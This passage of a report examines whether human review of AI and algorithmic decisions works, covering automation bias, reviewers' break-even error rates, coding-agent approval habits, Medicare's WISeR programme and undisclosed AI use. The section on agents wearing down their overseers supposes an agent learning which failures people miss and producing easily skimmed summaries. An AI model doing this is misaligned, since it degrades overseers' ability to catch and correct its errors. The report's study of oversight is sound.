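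The experiment would be feasible for an office of this size. Suppose that 10% of refusals are wrong and that 20% of the people wrongly refused get the decision overturned after letter A. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, the researchers would need about 2,900 refusals per letter, of which about 290 would be wrong. At 200 refusals a day, filling all four groups would take 58 working days. Four officers could decide the 11,600 claims again in another 58 days, at 9 minutes per claim.

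If letter B led to many more corrections than letter A, the persuasion experiments would have been a poor guide, and the sentence B adds would be worth including everywhere because it costs little. If only letter D led to many more corrections, the office should spend its money on officers who can reopen claims. If letter B increased appeals equally among people with correct and incorrect refusals, it would have made claimants more suspicious of the program without helping them recognise its mistakes.

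## Can the people who remain still overrule the machine?

Giving a claimant the phone number of an officer who can reopen her claim helps only if that officer can tell when the program was wrong. In several recent experiments, people who reviewed a machine's output adopted its biases or missed most of its dangerous mistakes, although they were free to disagree. Reviewers did better in two large field studies of professionals doing their normal work. It is less certain whether using AI also erodes the skill reviewers need, because the main studies have conflicting results.

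### How control weakens while authority stays the same

The officer at stage 3 is allowed to reject any recommendation, but automation bias makes her less likely to reject the wrong ones. She may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the program did not flag it. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information to catch them.

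The effort needed to overrule the machine also matters. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. At stage 3, an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to read the file to reject one.

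*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect on people's trust in the machine depends on the task. Even if hurrying doesn't make the officer more trusting, it limits how much of the file she can read.

Rare errors are hard to catch because a reviewer who has just seen 40 correct recommendations has little reason to expect a wrong one. As a machine improves, people can therefore become worse at supervising it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a better one.

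The machine may also determine what the reviewer sees. If an AI agent summarises a claimant's file and leaves out her employer's letter, an officer who reads only the summary sees no omission to object to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

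Managers can discourage staff from overruling a program without forbidding it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a member of a civil-society organisation said that caseworkers who use Avola, the benefits program, may have to write a report whenever they depart from its advice. Quality-assurance staff then check whether the departure was justified. Busy caseworkers have a reason to agree with the program if agreeing requires no report.

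Finally, reviewers may lose the skill to judge a case. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983). As a system does more, its operators get less practice, but they still have to take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest.

### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits program gets 50 of the day's 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of these errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

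- She corrects 15 of the 50 errors, which leaves 35.
- She overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 new errors.
- The office ends the day with 54 wrong decisions, 4 more than if nobody had reviewed them.

To break even, she would have to catch 19 of the 50 errors, or 38%. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

detection rate × machine's error rate > wrongful-override rate × (1 − machine's error rate)

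The table keeps the wrongful-override rate at 2% and changes the quality of the program.

| Program's errors per 1,000 decisions | Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | Detection rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 20 | about 20 | 98% |
| 10 | about 20 | Impossible |

As the program improves, a reviewer has to be more careful about which decisions she overturns. If she trusts the program, she might well overturn fewer, but she would probably also catch a smaller share of its errors.

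This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. If all 50 errors were wrongful refusals and all 19 bad overrides were payments to people not entitled to them, the reviewer would have spared 15 people a wrongful refusal but made 19 improper payments. Many people would accept that exchange.

The office also needs to know which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is difficult when people dispute the right outcome, such as whether a hiring decision was fair. Benefit claims are usually easier to judge. Officers could decide a random sample again, with 9 minutes per claim, without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. A sample of 2,000 claims would contain about 100 of the program's errors, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 9 percentage points. The work would take one officer 40 days.

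### Green's review and later experiments

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies and official documents and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms without evidence that people could do so. Police in London, for example, believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Training people and telling them to verify the output did not remove automation bias.

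Green concluded that policies requiring human oversight make flawed algorithms look safe and shift blame to frontline staff. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval.

His review was written before language models were widely used, but later experiments with flawed advice support much of it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for each of four jobs. They had four minutes per job, or about 48 seconds per CV. That is slightly less time than the officer at stage 3 has per claim. The CVs were of similar quality, but names and club memberships signalled each candidate's race.

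With no AI advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor. Because the candidates were about equally qualified, the discrimination appeared only in the pattern of choices, as it did with Amazon's CV program.

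Professionals did not reliably correct bias either. The European Commission tested 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. But an early account by EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, reported that participants largely ignored the advice and followed their own preferences, such as trusting some nationalities more than others. Their independence from the AI therefore did not safeguard against discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025). In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness, and they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

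Experiments with online workers probably overstate automation bias among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that did not report the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did report it under those conditions had much weaker evidence.

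### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide unusually detailed data on how supervision changes with experience. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

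Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether people interrupt the actions that would do the most harm. They most often stepped in to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of interruptions they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

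Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the benefits program's 50 errors would correct about 7.

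The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing user approval with an automated check. Developers who are protecting their own files might do better. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little because most actions are safe. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often developers detect problems. Still, the higher rejection rate suggests that people give more thought to one substantial decision than to dozens of small ones, which is also the hope behind anticipatory oversight.

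### Where review helped

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from child protection in an American county, where teams of about five social workers decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children. For some families, the teams could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. When the teams could consult the score, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

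The social workers did not simply follow the score. They investigated high-scoring children no more often with it than without it, but they became better at identifying children in danger. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the social workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation, which the algorithm had no access to.

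The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any group, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it would have done. Under realistic assumptions, people with the score did better than the algorithm's best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore strong evidence for giving social workers a score, but weaker evidence for keeping them once the score exists. It also resembles stage 2 of the benefits office much more than stage 3, because the teams received information instead of a recommended decision.

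Kaya and Bogers found a similar benefit in recruitment. They analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters who searched without the AI produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates. Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so searches with and without it may have involved different jobs. The system also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, a protection that most reviewers of a biased system do not have.

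### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Colonoscopy offers a direct test of Bainbridge's argument because doctors can perform it with or without an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

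*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss and treats the result as an early signal. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the season, a different mix of patients or a trend that had already begun could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

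| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's result changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

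Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Skill might therefore dip while doctors use AI regularly and recover after they stop. That would be reassuring for a planned return to unaided work, but not for a sudden failure, when reviewers would have to take over when their skills were weakest.

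Other research is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but it included only six endoscopists.

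All these doctors still performed every examination themselves. The officers at stage 4 stop deciding routine claims altogether, so they could lose more skill than any of these studies show.

### How agents may wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them. The user also has her own task to finish, so she starts approving requests without much thought. As the agent takes over more of the task, she gets less practice at judging the agent's work.

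Her approvals could then affect the next version of the agent. If its developer counts approval as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and she would approve these even faster. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but do not demonstrate it.

They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for someone to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that people are already running out of.

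The evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. Anthropic's test is consistent with the claim that repeated approval dulls attention, but in the company's usage data, experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that some people adapt. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether people lose their skills.

### Supports for reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that developers and employers could take to keep reviewers effective. The table includes several of these, along with others that the experiments suggest.

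| Support | How the benefits office could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first judgement | Officers record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation | Tested: it reduces over-reliance |
| Explanations | The program shows the grounds for its recommendation | Tested, with mixed results |
| A bias exercise before work | Officers take a test of their unconscious associations | Tested once in hiring, with a modest benefit |
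| Easier corrections | Rejecting a recommendation takes no more work than accepting it | Tested in a labelling task: people corrected more errors when it took less effort |
| Planted errors | Managers insert invented claims with known mistakes | Anthropic's test used one to measure attention, not to improve it |
| Workload limits and breaks | The office caps the number of claims per officer and rotates tasks | Indirect: detection was lower later in coding sessions |
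| Practice without the machine | Officers regularly decide some claims unaided | None of the colonoscopy studies tested scheduled practice |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on a machine, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an officer can quickly check "the program counted your March overtime as regular income" against a payslip, but would find it much harder to check a long argument about a claimant's likely future earnings.

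Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations through reaction times, before screening CVs. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The experiment did not show whether the effect would last through months of ordinary work.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may not suit every task. The Danish recruiters produced their fairest lists when they saw the AI's suggestions before searching. A list of candidates can widen a search, but an officer who sees a recommended refusal may stop looking. Mitchell and colleagues also note that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so few officers might use the method if it were optional.

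The office could plant errors to check whether its reviewers were paying attention, and managers could give those who missed them a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance. If managers used the results to rank staff, reviewers might learn to spot the invented claims without getting better at reading real ones.

Practice without the machine could be useful even before anyone proves that it preserves skill. *The oversight paradox* compares it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. If officers decided 50 randomly chosen claims unaided each day, it would take the equivalent of one officer's working day. After 40 days, the office would also have the 2,000 independent decisions it needs to measure how well its reviewers perform.

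The best-tested support, an independent first judgement, is difficult to fit into stage 3. The two officers would have time to form their own view of only 100 claims a day, leaving the other 900 unreviewed. If the office's measurements showed that hurried review of those 900 added more errors than it removed, letting the program decide them would be more accurate than having an officer sign them, and the office could state in its letters that the program had made the decision.

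## Are people being replaced without disclosure?

Public bodies and companies have used software in decisions without telling the people affected, or have admitted using it without explaining what it did. Nobody knows how common this is, because most known cases came to light through lawsuits, leaks or conspicuous mistakes. A benefits office, for example, might not disclose that a program decides its claims because claimants could trust the office less, and because an officer's signature on the decisions could keep the program outside stricter rules.

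### Four kinds of concealment

| Kind | What it would look like in the benefits office | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden use | The office tells no claimant that it has a program | A British immigration tool recommended action on people's cases without their being told |
| Hidden role | The letter mentions a program but not how much weight it had | Medicare, the US public health insurer, uses AI to review requests for care |
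| Nominal signature | An officer signs refusals she has no time to read | Doctors at the insurer Cigna signed refusals in batches |
| Unreported staff use | An officer pastes claims into a chatbot without telling the director | A court intern used ChatGPT against the judge's policy |

The Cigna case is an extreme example of a nominal signature. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American insurer's software picked out claims that did not match its list of accepted treatments, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The officer at stage 3 of the benefits office has 45 times as long. Cigna replied that the software was a simple matching tool rather than AI, and that it dealt with payment for treatment patients had already received, but neither point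 shows that a doctor could meaningfully check a claim in 1.2 seconds.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, seldom makes doctors get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, a programme called WISeR changed this in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Doctors there must now request approval for these services in advance or have their claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has hired six technology companies to do the reviews with the help of AI. The programme could affect up to 6.4 million people, according to an estimate cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

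CMS has never hidden that the companies use AI. On paper, software can approve care by itself but cannot refuse it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a goal of automatic approval wherever possible, but states that refusals "cannot be performed solely by technology". A clinician must review each one. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company, and patients can appeal if Medicare then denies the claim.

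Medicare's regular claims contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the technology company's decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, therefore concludes in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology companies. This is a transfer between companies, and GAO did not find that software had replaced the clinicians. GAO also found that the health department should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that its notice was only guidance and did not change what Medicare covers. The programme had been running for six months when the Senate voted in July on whether to take up a repeal.

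The records released so far do not show how much the AI influences decisions, and the best-known statistic can be read in two ways. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis which found that companies in Texas initially approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. People therefore reversed about 58% of the initial refusals. If those refusals were the software's proposals, and clinicians reversed them before anyone told the doctor, the clinicians were exercising real judgement. But if a clinician had already signed the refusals, the first human review missed many mistakes.

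EFF sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain the companies' contracts, any tests of their software and any audits. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first 1,000 or so pages of records. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Companies should normally answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF also quotes doctors whose patients were crying in pain while they waited.

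CMS's letters support the complaints about delays. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, published in Newsweek, Hanson reports that the agency confronted four of the six companies between January and March. It told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. It asked Virtix about blank letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

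Blank letters are also poor evidence of AI use, since people can send them too. In Ohio, there may have been no automated review at first. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, so a patient there who blamed an algorithm for a delay in January could have been wrong.

Hanson's article itself contains a small example of an AI's role being hidden. It ends with a notice that Newsweek staff used an AI assistant "to produce this story", but readers can't tell from the notice whether the assistant checked the spelling or wrote the paragraphs.

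### How the companies earn money from refusals

When the companies refuse a request, they receive a share of what Medicare saves, up to 20% according to EFF, and they earn nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists protections against wrongful refusals: the company loses its payment if the doctor or patient gets the refusal overturned, it bears the cost of resubmissions, and CMS audits its decisions and cuts its payments if it scores badly. EFF objects that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

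That is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because the cut also applies to the company's justified refusals. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and it makes 900 justified refusals and 100 wrongful ones. Patients and doctors get 20 of the wrongful ones overturned. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of handling resubmissions.

| Outcome | Company's income |
|---|---|
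| It makes only the 900 justified refusals | $90,000 |
| It adds the 100 wrongful ones and CMS makes no cut | $98,000 |
| It adds them and CMS cuts payments by 5% | $93,100 |
| It adds them and CMS cuts payments by 10% | $88,200 |

In this example, companies profit from wrongful refusals unless CMS imposes the full 10% cut. The protection therefore depends on how many refusals CMS audits, how readily it lowers a score, and whether companies believe CMS would end their contracts.

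The other main protection is that a clinician reviews each refusal. After the lawsuit produced over 800 more pages in October, EFF questioned whether these clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, using standardised, evidence-based procedures. Both could be right, since a licensed clinician can follow a standard procedure and still spend far too little time on a case. Three facts about each refusal would settle most of the argument: what the software recommended, how long the clinician spent on the case, and whether she had departed from the software's recommendations in similar cases.

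### Immigration decisions in Britain

*New report*, published in October 2026 by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, alleges "near total secrecy" about AI in the immigration system. It lists tools that estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarise their interviews, search migrants' phones and mark suspected sham marriages with a red or green light. The group accuses officials of routinely citing national security to refuse or redact information. Pete Wishart, an MP who wrote one of its forewords, criticises the Home Office for not telling asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases.

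"Near total secrecy" is too strong for at least one of these tools, because in 2025 the Home Office published its own evaluation of the program that summarises asylum interviews. The program saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but the evaluators removed 9% of its summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office says such tools assist caseworkers, who still make the decisions. That addresses the fear that software grants or refuses asylum on its own, but not Wishart's objection, because an applicant who doesn't know the summary exists cannot point out that it omits her account of being tortured.

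The charge of secrecy is better supported for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends cases for action. Privacy International, another campaign group, had to use freedom-of-information requests to learn how it worked. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the Home Office did not specifically tell people when the tool processed their cases. Officials had to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. For someone the tool has singled out, whether it counts as AI matters less than the rule on written reasons, which gives busy officials a reason to agree with it, as Avola's reporting rule may do.

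### When "a person reviews it" changes the legal category

When American federal agencies use "high-impact" AI, they must apply extra safeguards such as an impact assessment, staff training and a way to appeal. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency can therefore argue that a tool is not high-impact because an employee makes the final decision.

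Froude (2026) points out in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security has argued this for several immigration tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. One is a border surveillance tower that detects people in camera images and alerts agents. The department states in its public inventory of AI systems that the tower "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

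Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that regularly sues the administration, but her example relies on the department's own entry. Her broader claim, that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it, is stronger than necessary. Influence can help, as it did when seeing a risk score made American social workers better at finding children in danger. An agent who receives an alert can also check whether the image shows a person or a cow.

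The stronger objection, as with the program at stage 4, is that agents who review the alerts cannot tell what the tower missed or whether it monitors some places more closely than others. The department may be right that an alert is not the principal basis for an arrest, but the alert could still be the main reason an officer approached one group of people and not another. The EU Court of Justice took a more practical approach in the SCHUFA credit case by asking how strongly the lender relied on the score.

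### Courts and federal rules

In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy and without telling him. A law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both rulings went out before the usual checks were complete.

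Neals therefore did not know that his own signature was misleading. A rule that judges must disclose their use of AI would not have helped, because he could not have disclosed what staff had hidden from him. Lawyers in the two cases discovered the problem only because the text contained errors. If the software had quoted real cases accurately, the rulings would probably still stand and nobody outside the judges' offices would know how staff had produced them.

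Federal agencies have been more open about using AI to write rules. Before an agency adopts a rule, it must normally invite public comments and consider them. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report, describes how two agencies use AI to handle these comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation discloses in its published plans that it uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their tone.

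The plans reveal that the software exists, but its role in a particular rule can stay hidden. Suppose a town supports a new safety rule but warns that it cannot meet the deadline. If the software files the comment under "support" and officials read only the totals, they never see the warning. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made with AI under this requirement. An agency worried about such a challenge has a motive to describe its software's role vaguely.

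### Why people and organisations conceal it

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when people or organisations admit to using AI. Participants consistently trusted managers, professors, analysts and investment funds less when they admitted it than when they said nothing. Participants also seemed to regard the use of AI as less legitimate. The effect on trust persisted when the admission was reworded and when disclosure was compulsory. An AI label may do little to make an argument less persuasive, but it can still reduce trust in the person who attaches it.

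The experiments also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Concealment is therefore a gamble. If *D* is the trust a person loses by admitting it, *E* the trust she loses if she is exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure, concealment costs her less on average when:

*p* × *E* < *D*

If someone loses twice as much trust when her use of AI is exposed as when she admits it, and she cares only about trust, she will conceal it whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a well-edited report, the chance is probably far below that at present. Audits could make honesty the better choice by raising the chance of exposure, even if people remained just as suspicious of AI.

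In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. That work could be anything from an email to a legal opinion, so the figure is not an estimate of how many decisions machines make.

*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports some reasons people may not disclose their use of AI. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks. Some respondents were ashamed to admit using AI. Others feared that a simple label would make colleagues think they had done none of the work, and would rather explain what they had used AI for. One respondent described their role in a task as "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". People who only nominally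 sign off on automated decisions probably feel the same way.

Some failures to disclose AI use are unintentional. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people did creative tasks partly with AI and, a week later, often misremembered which ideas and sentences had been their own. An honest officer who drafts letters with a chatbot might therefore under-report how much of the reasoning came from it.

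The same paper contrasts a survey of 816 researchers, 81% of whom had used AI in their work, with a review of over 2,000 articles on medical education, only 2.5% of which disclosed any AI use. The difference between these figures isn't the share of articles that conceal AI use, because the samples cover different people and journals often exempt help with language from disclosure. But even if only one article in ten had used AI in a way that required disclosure, three-quarters of those articles would have failed to disclose it.

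Organisations have another reason to conceal a machine's role, because a human who reviews decisions in name only can keep a system outside stricter rules such as Article 22 of the GDPR. In the United States, having such a reviewer may let an agency avoid an impact assessment and an appeals process, so the agency has little reason to measure how much that person actually reviews.

### What public registers record

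Public registers are the main official remedy for undisclosed use of algorithms. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with people directly. According to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the register held only 33 records in January 2025, about a year after the government made publication compulsory, though it has grown since. A 2023 National Audit Office survey found that 37% of 87 public bodies, or about 32, were already using AI, and many of them had more than one tool.

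The American inventory is much larger. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported in April 2026 that federal agencies had listed over 3,000 uses of AI for 2025. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Nobody can calculate what share of tools either country's inventory covers, because there is no independent count of the tools that should be listed.

The registers contain less information about how much a tool influences decisions. On the British form, departments are asked to describe how a tool fits into a decision and what human review takes place, so readers may learn a good deal. The American inventory records whether an agency considers a tool high-impact. But neither requires an agency to publish how often staff reject a tool's recommendations or how long they spend on each case. Agencies also judge for themselves whether a tool has enough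 influence to be covered, so an agency that underestimates a tool's influence may leave it out of the British register or not apply the American safeguards to it.

Even a flawed register entry can be useful. Froude could dispute how Homeland Security classified the surveillance tower because the department had published its reasoning. But the intern's use of ChatGPT would not have appeared in any register, because the court did not know about it.

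### Measuring how often it happens

Suppose journalists and campaigners have found ten cases of undisclosed substitution in a country's public services. If they find half of all cases, there are about 20. If they find one in 50, there are about 500. The ten cases don't show which estimate is closer, and they won't be typical. The judges' staff were found out because of errors, and campaigners look hardest at immigration and health care. An undisclosed program that makes good decisions about parking permits would attract neither kind of attention, so known cases probably make concealed automation look rarer and more error-prone than it is.

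Estimating how often people are replaced without disclosure requires a random sample of decisions, including those nobody suspects. Auditors could draw 1,000 refusals from all the agencies in a country and compare each refusal letter with the software's logs. They would record whether a program recommended the outcome, how long a person had the file open, and whether the person changed anything. If software had replaced a person without disclosure in 20% of refusals, the sample would estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Participation would have to be compulsory, since the agencies with the most to hide would be the most likely to decline.

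Logged review times can mislead. An officer may correctly approve an obvious case in 20 seconds, while another may leave a file open during lunch. The auditors could therefore have independent officers decide some of the cases again, as in the benefits office's check on its own reviewers.

Staff who use a chatbot on their own phones leave no trace in an agency's logs. An anonymous survey can reach some of them, especially if it protects people who admit to breaking a rule. In one established method, each employee secretly tosses a coin. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes", and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully whether they have used AI on a case without telling their manager. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the total is still informative:

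true rate = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

If 600 of 1,000 employees answer "yes", about 500 do so because of the coin. The other 100 come from the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%. The added privacy widens the margin of error to about 6 percentage points either way.

Researchers can also estimate the use of language models in written work without asking anyone. Models overuse certain words, so a sudden rise in those words across thousands of documents indicates how much of the text models wrote or heavily revised. In 2024, Liang and colleagues applied this method to peer reviews for major AI conferences and estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The method cannot identify which authors used a model, and it would not work on benefit decisions that an agency prints from a template.

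CMS could start with WISeR, because it already audits the companies' decisions for accuracy. It could require them to log the software's recommendation and the time the clinician spent on every refusal, and publish the results for a random sample. If clinicians regularly spent several minutes on a case and rejected a good share of the software's mistaken refusals, that would be much better evidence that the safeguard works than a statement that a clinician was involved.

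## Do the losses accumulate, and can they be reversed?

If Medicare published every year how long its reviewers took and how often they overrode the software, the figures would eventually show whether clinicians were giving up decisions to it. No public service appears to have kept such records for long enough to show whether losses of control accumulate. The best evidence so far comes from two benefits scandals and a large study of chatbot conversations, which reveals little about institutions. Governments corrected the problems in both scandals, but only years after the harm began and under pressure from outside the agencies.

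### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Under its definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone who opposes a plan to clear a forest might submit a public comment, written by a chatbot, that misstates her view. Losing a skill is not enough by itself, since a driver who has GPS loses little if she cannot navigate by the stars.

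A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
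|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that did not fit her values | 0.018% |
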